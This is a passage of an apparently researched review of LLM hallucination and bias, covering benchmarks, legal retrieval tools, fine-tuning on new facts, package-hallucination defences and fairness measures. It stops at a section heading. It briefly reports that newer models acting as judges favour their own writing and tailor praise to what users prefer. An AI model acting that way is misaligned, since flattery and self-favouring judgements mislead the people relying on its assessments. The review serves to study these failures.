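Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on preferences, where people or another model choose the better of several answers, reduces hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The correct answer to a popular misconception is usually well documented, so the model may already have learned it, and training may only need to make that answer more likely. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it has no learned answer to favor, so training can only teach it to abstain.

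Further training can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies with similar results. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on data labelled by people can make a model less factual when the data contain knowledge or text that is new to the model. Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make it less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

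When a builder fine-tunes a shared model on their firm's documents, the unfamiliar product names and prices might teach it to guess again, even if the developer had trained it to abstain. The builder can check this by asking the model the same unanswerable questions before and after fine-tuning.

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on abstention. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about art, research papers, geography, history and science. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often, especially on obscure subjects, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reasoning reduced abstention. So a developer can't assume that training a model to reason better will also make it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

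The 350 questions also help separate the effect of a domain from the effect of obscurity. For art and research papers, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for real but little-known works and for works they had made up. The models often abstained on the invented works but struggled with the real ones. The domain itself did not seem to make much difference.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains a few traces of a real painting in a local gallery but none of an invented one. Those traces give the model some chance of guessing correctly, and the usual scoring rewards guessing. If so, a developer who trains a model to reject invented names, and tests it only on those, could overestimate how well it will abstain in use, where a lawyer is more likely to ask about an obscure real case than about one that doesn't exist.

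### The same models in law, research, medicine and coding

The main test in *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5–30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After the tested model answers the opening question, another model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

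An automated judge then looks up the sources, including the full text of PDFs where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong or does not support it. For coding, the judge checks whether packages and functions exist and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds any that do not. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
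|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

A true claim counts as a hallucination in these rates if its citation doesn't support it, and a model without web search has to cite from memory. The rates therefore don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The coding rates can't be compared directly with the others because they count whole answers instead of single claims.

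Comparisons within a column are more useful, and they show that general improvements helped some domains more than others. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 reduced the rate by 27% in coding and 22% in medicine, but by only 12–13% in law and research. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 reduced the rate by 28% in law but did not reduce it in medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 31% lower rate than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 in coding, but nearly the same rate in medicine. Someone building a medical product who saw only the average across domains would have expected too much from both reasoning and the larger Claude model.

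More reasoning did not steadily reduce hallucination either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at 45–46% at all three levels tested. With more reasoning, both models made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make errors.

Web search made the largest difference, but not in every domain. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 85% to 29% in medicine and from 84% to 30% in research. It brought no measurable benefit to Opus 4.5 in coding, where the rate rose from 26% to 29%, or to GPT-5.2 in law, where the rate rose from 34% to 36%. With at most 1,500 claims per model in law and 600 answers in coding, either rise could easily be chance.

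On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a wrong reference from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. It reduced the share of claims that the source did not support from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Part of this difference is probably because Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. A model can therefore lower its rate of unsupported claims by citing pages it can read, although a scientist might prefer the paper.

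In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more often in later answers of a conversation, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. In coding, models hallucinated less often as the conversation went on, perhaps because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A test with single questions could therefore underestimate hallucination in legal conversations and overestimate it in coding.

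Small differences between models deserve little weight. Fan and colleagues checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten research answers. It agreed with human checkers 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them 88% of the time, while two people agreed 93% of the time. There was no similar check in the other domains.

The same models hallucinate far less on easier tests. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that hallucination rates in the GPT-5 family can be as low as about 1%, even without web browsing, on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5's average rate on *HalluHard* was 72%. A developer could truthfully advertise the first figure, but a law firm could learn very little from it about the errors to expect in its own work.

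### Accuracy and abstention in the newest models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It penalises wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. According to the company's launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

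The company launched a harder version in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The **net score** rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.
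- The **hallucination rate** is incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Because it excludes correct answers, it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by a much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

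A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. A model that answered 10 questions out of 100 correctly, answered 7 incorrectly and declined the other 83 would have a hallucination rate of 8%, because it answered 7 of the 90 questions it didn't get right. But 7 of its 17 answers would be wrong. Fable 5.2 has a far higher hallucination rate, yet only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. A builder who wants reliable answers therefore needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

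The penalty also affects which model is better. The table applies the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues to Fable 5.2 and to an invented model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, like Gemini's. The invented model answers 1.6% of the questions incorrectly.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented model that abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 60 |
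| 50% | 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 75% | 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 90% | 9 | −29 | 46 |

The net score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which suits an application where the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Fable 5.2 scores higher than the invented model at that threshold, but lower at a threshold of 75%. At 90%, Fable's current answers would score lower than abstaining on every question. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable because its prompt didn't mention the larger penalties, and it might have abstained more often if it had. Running the benchmark with several stated thresholds would show whether Fable can abstain more often when the penalty is larger.

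Artificial Analysis also publishes net scores by domain, in a chart that colours each model relative to the best and worst models in that domain. A builder can use the chart to find the strongest model in law, but not to tell whether models generally do worse in law than in health. The chart therefore can't show whether progress has been even across domains.

Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the overall scores. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and when it launched the new version, the public and private sets gave nearly identical results across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991.

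Developers now seem to have more reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the company's general Intelligence Index to less hallucination and better performance as an agent. Argon scored 53, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. If less hallucination raises a model's score on a widely followed general index, developers no longer have to choose between a good score and fewer false answers, which is close to the change Kalai and colleagues wanted.

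Another of the company's benchmarks, based on legal work, uses a much stricter rule. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Under this rule, a model needs to be far more reliable on each claim than it does for short questions. If a document contains 50 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To reach 90%, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance. A threshold that works well for single questions can therefore be much too low for long documents.

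### Which weaknesses newer models have lost

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held. For each finding, they repeated the same test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

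By that measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had become stronger. Most findings no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

Language models have largely stopped inventing references. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Models have also mostly stopped miscounting letters. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues used such miscounting as an example of hallucination because DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds.

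Two other kinds of hallucination, false claims in niche domains and invented names for software packages, have weakened but not disappeared. This fits the argument that errors about obscure facts are the hardest to fix. A model can learn one general method for counting the letters in any word, but no such method will give it the name of a rarely used package. However, Queen and Zou did not test this explanation, and models may have improved on some kinds of hallucination earlier than on others.

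The results for references look much better than those in *HalluHard*, where Claude Opus 4.5 without web search gave a wrong reference for 39% of its claims about research. The newer models may well be better, but the tests also differ. Half of the research questions in *HalluHard* come from little-cited papers, and the model must give a suitable source for each claim. In a short literature review, the model can cite famous works that it recalls well. A research assistant may therefore still invent references for some kinds of request.

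The three findings that became stronger concern judgement and randomness, not factual knowledge. Models that judge text now favour their own writing more, their praise depends more on what the user prefers, and the numbers they pick are even less random. The first finding could distort research on hallucination, because many studies use one model to judge another. *HalluHard* uses GPT-5-mini to judge other GPT-5 models as well as Claude and Gemini. The judge's verdicts depend on the text of the cited sources, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging style would.

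Queen and Zou's categories describe a trend across models, so an effect can count as expired even if it remains strong in some models. Their 20 models include small ones that anyone can download. A firm that builds on one of these can't rely on an improvement seen mainly in the largest commercial systems.

Newer models also don't do better on every hard test. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds, where an evaluator can check every claim against a complete record of what is true. On its 12 hardest settings, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, compared with 15.5% for OpenAI's older o3. A setting counted as hard if at least five models hallucinated 20% of the time or more on it, so these averages are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

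Claude Opus 4.6's error rate ranged from 0% to 46% across the 12 settings, which all belong to the same benchmark and differ only in the level of the test and how it is written out as text. In the setting where Opus did worst, o3 had a rate of 14%, but in the one where Opus made no errors, o3 had a rate of 4%. Neither model was safer in every setting, so a builder with a similar task would have to test both in the format the product will use.

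## What retrieval and application-specific tuning add, and what they cost

Many general fixes help in one task and fail in another, but this is a reason to prefer application-specific work only if that work does better. Builders can add retrieval, or tune the model's weights or instructions for the task. Like general fixes, both approaches can fail on a new model or make something else worse.

### Legal research tools in 2024

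Retrieval is appealing in law because a tool can look up a case instead of relying on what the model learned in training. By early 2024, several companies were selling legal research tools built this way, and some promised that their tools would avoid or eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters.

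The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about law that varies by place or has changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations.

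| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closest to testing the same model with and without retrieval. Retrieval seems to have helped, but the tools still gave misleading answers to between one in six and one in three questions.

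Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but among complete answers, 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with 46% from Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues say Ask Practical Law AI answered so few questions because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. Westlaw's tool gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so its answers contained more claims that could be wrong.

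Whether a tool hallucinates also depends on how hallucination is defined. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but a citation can meet that standard by linking to a real case that has nothing to do with the question. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case that a different judge had decided.

These rates are out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates were never estimates for everyday use.

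### Failing to find a source and failing to follow it

A retrieval system can fail in its search or in how the model uses the results. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI found a source on moral turpitude, a different legal concept. A better model could have done little with that source except decline to answer. Westlaw's tool found a relevant case about the online game Second Life but presented the defendant's policy as the court's view, a mistake that better search would not have prevented.

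Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the hallucinated answers to identify likely causes. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had several causes.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
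| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Reading and reasoning errors contributed to about 20% of all Westlaw answers (61% of 33%), but only 5% of Lexis+ AI answers (28% of 17%). A shared model that reads more carefully could therefore have helped Westlaw much more than Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI had more to gain from better search, which only its builder could provide. Errors involving sources that did not apply are harder to attribute to the model or the search, because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved but not the passages they gave the model. The model may never have received the sentence that mattered.

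*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) separates the causes more cleanly by testing every combination of several search systems and models. It counts any answer the retrieved text does not support as a hallucination, even a correct one, because a lawyer could not verify it from the sources. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) checks individual claims in two languages and still finds weaknesses in both search and generation.

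Legal search is difficult partly because the right provision may share few words with the question. In one example from *Legal-DC* (2026), a system retrieved passages about purchases but missed the rule that links ownership to a duty to register under one's real name. Adding a self-reflection step raised recall, the share of relevant material retrieved, for all three models tested, from 75–78% to 80–86%. This is good evidence that the method transfers between models, though it comes from a single legal benchmark.

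### Later comparisons with general chatbots

General chatbots have improved since 2024, so specialised tools now face stronger competition. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of legal research from October 2025, put 200 questions about US law to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Accuracy counted for half of the score. All four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025).

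The legal tools did score six points higher than ChatGPT on whether valid authorities supported the answer. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* calls this difference material because lawyers have to check what they rely on. The comparison may overstate how well specialised tools perform, because at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

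In medicine, the evidence conflicts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to real questions from clinicians and ranked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, first on every aspect. But *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a paper that found general models did better than specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and a reply that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion. Both results could be right, since a tool built to answer clinicians' questions from current literature has little advantage on an exam. General models also get some of the same benefit from ordinary web search, which greatly reduced medical hallucinations on *HalluHard*.

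### Fine-tuning on new facts

A builder could fine-tune the model on the facts it lacks instead of retrieving documents. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the model's recall of facts it has already learned. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

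The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5–10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy on the separate questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues described the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

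where K is the number of known examples learned, divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half of the dataset is unknown. A model that has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones has K = 0.5 and U = 0.05, for a predicted accuracy of 40.1%. Once it has learned everything, U is 0.5 and accuracy falls to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. After brief training, the model still answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly, but after 50 passes through the data this fell to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts stayed at 98.4%.

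One possible reason is that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, according to evidence cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). A firm that trains a model on its product names might therefore find them in answers about other companies.

Builders can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or removing unknown examples, but then the model does not learn the new facts. Retrieval is a safer way to supply facts such as a price list, while fine-tuning is better suited to teaching the model how to use what it has already learned. Builders also have to repeat the removal for each base model, because a fact that one model has learned may be new to its replacement. These results come from testing one older model on short questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a current product.

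### Specialised and general medical models

The fairest way to test whether fine-tuning on a field's data reliably helps is to compare each tuned model with the general model it was built from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this for medical models, using questions that require critical reading of biomedical articles, and gave the models the full text. Scores were often similar, and the general model sometimes did better. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair, Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B.

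Other comparisons have found mostly similar results. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), which tests advice on HIV care, medically fine-tuned models did no better than general ones, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to narrow training, which can fit a model to particular benchmarks and weaken the broad language skills needed for ambiguous cases. Medical training texts also contain a lot of formal knowledge but little of the informal language clinicians use at work.

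Specialised models can still be useful when model size is limited. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general models consistently did better than medical ones, but that the medical models did well for their size. On multilingual medical questions from *HealMed* (2026), the specialised HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3%, about the same as the 60.9% averaged by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general model. A hospital that has to run a model on its own computers might reasonably choose the smaller one.

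All these tests measure answer quality, not hallucination alone. Except for the matched pairs, they compare models that also differ in age, size and original training, so they cannot isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning. They do show that a model labeled "medical" does not necessarily give better medical answers.

### The same fixes on different code models

Computer code allows a clearer test of hallucination because researchers can check the package names a model gives against public lists of real software packages, the ready-made components that a program can import. An invented name can also create a security risk, because an attacker can register it and publish malicious code under it for people to install.

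Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tried three fixes on two models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B:

- **Retrieval** added five statements about relevant packages to the prompt, from a database covering the 20,000 most popular Python packages.
- **Self-refinement** asked the model whether each package it had suggested was real, and had it try again up to five times if not.
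- **Fine-tuning** retrained the model on earlier answers, with the invented packages removed.

The table gives the percentage of suggested packages that did not exist, and the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a coding test.

| | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Self-refinement | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |
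| HumanEval before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| HumanEval after fine-tuning | 25.3 | 16.4 |

Retrieval halved the rate at which CodeLlama invented packages but reduced DeepSeek's by only a quarter. Self-refinement cut DeepSeek's rate by a fifth and hardly affected CodeLlama, which tended to call every package real, including those it had invented. Fine-tuning reduced the rate most in both models, but DeepSeek then solved only half as many coding problems, a loss that measuring only invented packages would have missed.

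*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight small models and four programming languages. It also corrected an error in earlier methods, which could count built-in components such as Python's "math" as invented because package lists omit them. This error could inflate the measured hallucination rate in Python by up to 9.4 points.

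Their results include greedy decoding, a general fix, for comparison. It makes a model always choose the most probable next fragment of text instead of picking partly at random, and it requires no knowledge of packages. The next table averages their results over the eight models.

| Language | No fix | Greedy decoding | Retrieval | Models that retrieval made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 19% | 11% | 0 of 8 |
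| Ruby | 35% | 30% | 12% | 0 of 8 |
| Rust | 38% | 35% | 13% | 1 of 8 |
| JavaScript | 23% | 18% | 36% | 7 of 8 |

Across all four languages, greedy decoding, the general fix, achieved about a third of retrieval's reduction. In JavaScript, however, greedy decoding helped and retrieval did harm. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the JavaScript package index or the search settings. Retrieval therefore has to be checked in each new setting, even when the task and the model stay the same.

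Self-refinement was no more reliable. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Python from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. Self-refinement had helped the same DeepSeek model in 2024, with different prompts.

*PackMonitor* (2026) uses a more specific defence, monitoring package names while the model is writing them. Spracklen and colleagues pointed out that an invented name passes any check against a public list as soon as an attacker registers it. General progress has also made the problem smaller. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models invent fewer packages and that most of the names they still invent are one-offs, which attackers would find harder to predict.

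### Tuning a task to reduce bias

Application-level work on bias has had mixed results too. Balancing the numbers of men and women in a task's data hardly helped in the biography experiments, but Jha, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Biased or Flawed?*, had more success by improving the skill the task required. They began with BBQ questions about nationality. In one, the writer invites a British friend and a Japanese friend to a gathering, and the model must identify who was rude. The text does not include this information, so the right answer is "Not in background".

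The models nearly always named someone anyway. But they also failed on ordinary unanswerable questions about Wikipedia articles, where Llama 2 7B gave the right response 8% of the time. Jha and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent bias was a failure to notice missing information. They fine-tuned three models on 284,592 general reading questions, half of them unanswerable, without any data designed to counter stereotypes. They made more unanswerable questions by deleting the text that contained the answer.

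| Model | Unanswerable BBQ questions, correct before and after | Answerable BBQ questions, correct before and after | Stereotyped responses to unanswerable questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8% → 83% | 82% → 69% | 19% → 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% → 88% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 2% |
| Phi-2 | 2% → 75% | 77% → 64% | 22% → 2% |

Jha and colleagues report that stereotyped answers fell by over 60%. For these three models, the average rate of such answers on unanswerable questions fell by more than 90%, from 23% to under 2%. The tuned models also did well on questions about age, gender, disability and appearance, although Phi-2's results varied. Because the training data did not target any group, this is good evidence that a fix for a task can help many groups.

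The tuning lowered the scores of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 by 13 points each on answerable BBQ questions, though both models improved on answerable questions about Wikipedia articles, which were closer to their training data. Like Open-DeBias, the tuning mainly teaches a model when to abstain, so it would do little for a tool that ranks job applicants.

Many builders who fine-tune use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper than changing every weight. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two small matrices, so that an input x produces

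Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Such a small update might fit most of the data well but fit smaller groups poorly. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, using language and image models on tasks such as detecting hate speech and translating sentences about people's jobs.

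One study found no consistent sign that LoRA treats groups less fairly than full fine-tuning. For hate speech about religious groups, the method that looked fairer could differ between Llama 2 and Mistral. In classifying photographs by gender, LoRA looked less fair on one base model but not on a stronger one, and the result could also depend on the fairness measure. A builder can therefore use LoRA, the cheaper method, without assuming that it will increase bias, but still has to test the result on the chosen base model. Fine-tuning of either kind also carries a safety risk. *Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025) found that even harmless task data can weaken a model's existing safeguards, by an amount that depends on the task.

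Tuning the instructions avoids changing the model's weights. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, studied social media messages sent during disasters. One message addresses anyone with horses that need shelter from a wildfire and gives a link. Llama 3 classified it as a request for help, although the writer was offering help. The model classified it correctly when the researchers had it first describe the writer's goal and then use that description as a hint.

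The study compared such hints with a general request to "remove bias" from the answer. For messages about one wildfire, the general request lowered Llama 3's F1 score from 80.8 to 79.6 and Mistral's from 77.6 to 74.0, while the hint raised them to 88.7 and 81.8. The hint improved results in every English test, but in other languages it was the best method in only 8 of 12 cases. Hints written by a different model worked almost as well in most tests, so they also transferred across models. These results support precise instructions over vague ones. But "bias" here means neglecting a writer's goal or situation, not treating social groups unequally, so the study doesn't show whether similar hints would make hiring or lending fairer.

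### What each application has to supply

The amounts of data and labour in these studies were often large:

| Work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against invented packages (Spracklen and colleagues) | 560,000 training examples |
| Fine-tuning for unanswerable questions (Jha and colleagues) | 284,592 training examples |
| Testing three legal tools and GPT-4 (Magesh and colleagues) | 808 answers, scored by hand |
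| Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B (Ding and colleagues) | 130 GB of memory for the gradients alone |

To measure whether a fix works, a builder has to know which answers are wrong. Public lists make this easy for software packages, but in law someone has to read the cited cases. With 202 answers and an error rate of 17%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so a builder could easily miss an improvement to 14%.

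To compare groups, Ding and colleagues needed to know which group each example concerned. If a tool wrongly rejects 20% of one group and 25% of another, a builder needs about 1,100 labelled cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. A small firm may not have that many applicants, and some groups will always be small. Training on general reading questions removes the need for demographic data during tuning, but testing the result still requires it.

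Magesh and colleagues call their hand-scoring "expensive and time-consuming", and they argue that decisions about adopting legal AI should account for this. Experts also sometimes disagree. When a fourth person independently scored 48 of the answers, the overall verdict matched in 85% of cases. A lawyer who checks every claim and citation also loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

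**Retesting after updates.** The legal tools changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing them, and outsiders could not tell whether the change came from the vendor or the underlying model. The work an update creates depends on the fix. Djire and colleagues note that fine-tuning ties a defence to one version of a model, so a builder who changes models has to train again. A builder can reuse a document collection with a new model, but still has to check how the model uses it and keep the documents up to date.

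This work recurs in every application. If scoring one legal answer takes 15 minutes, a test with 202 questions takes about 50 hours. If 100 firms each repeat the test after an update to the model they share, the total is about 5,000 hours. The model's developer could test for common reading errors once and publish the results. Each firm would then need to test only its own documents, search system and users' questions.

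## Whether the same output is a fault in every task

A developer can test for common errors on behalf of 100 firms only if the firms agree on what an error is. A children's publisher may want a model to add a dragon to a picture of a forest, while an insurer wants it to mention only what is in the photograph of a damaged car. A general fix that stops the model from inventing things helps the insurer and harms the publisher. In a table of results, the harm to the publisher looks the same as a technical failure, such as a probe that misreads another model's activations, but a better method would not prevent it.

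### Equal shares or real-world shares

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as the distance between a model's output and whatever distribution the application calls for. For gender and occupation, they consider two such distributions. One gives men and women equal shares of every occupation, and the other gives them their actual shares in US labour statistics. For each occupation, they compute

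distance = ½ Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the desired share, q is the model's share, and the sum covers men and women. They then average the distances over all occupations. A distance of zero is ideal.

In the US statistics, 92% of dental assistants are women. The table shows how three invented models would score on this occupation.

| Share of women in the model's output | Distance from equal shares | Distance from real-world shares |
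|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 71% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 92% | 0.31 | 0 |

The first model is unbiased by one standard and clearly biased by the other, and the third model is the reverse. The compromise in the middle row meets neither standard.

The best model depends on the task. A company estimating how many uniforms to make in each size needs the 92% figure, while a school that wants stories for a careers leaflet might prefer 50%. Neither figure should affect an employer's choice between a man and a woman who apply for the same job, because the share of women in an occupation doesn't describe either applicant. Shrestha and Srinivasan warn that real-world shares often reflect inequality, and that builders need to justify using them in each case.

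Researchers measured the output of five models on short sentences that link a gendered word to an occupation, such as "my sister works as a" followed by a job.

| Model | Distance from equal shares | Distance from real-world shares |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0009 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.002 | 0.116 |

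Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that these models have no bias by the equal standard. This is hard to reconcile with the strong occupational stereotypes that Sivakumar and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and the measure may be the reason. It compares the model's loss, apparently averaged per word, on the male and female versions of a sentence. If the average is 3.0 for "he" and 3.1 for "she", the measure turns this into shares of 52% and 48%, which it scores as only 0.0006 from equal. But over a six-word sentence, the difference adds up to 0.6, which makes the "he" version 1.8 times as probable. The table shows how much the choice of standard matters, but it is weak evidence that the models treat men and women equally.

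Fine-tuning can move a model towards equal shares or real-world shares, but not towards both. Training towards real-world shares reduced the distance from them by 54% in Llama 3.2 3B and 57% in Llama 3.1 8B, and necessarily moved the models away from equal shares in most occupations. In three older BERT-type models, training removed over 99% of the distance from equal shares but only 60–67% of the distance from real-world shares. Equal shares transfer more easily because the model can learn one answer and apply it to occupations it did not see in training. Developers who choose targets by how well they transfer will therefore tend to choose equal shares, whether or not they suit the application.

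### When treating groups alike is the mistake

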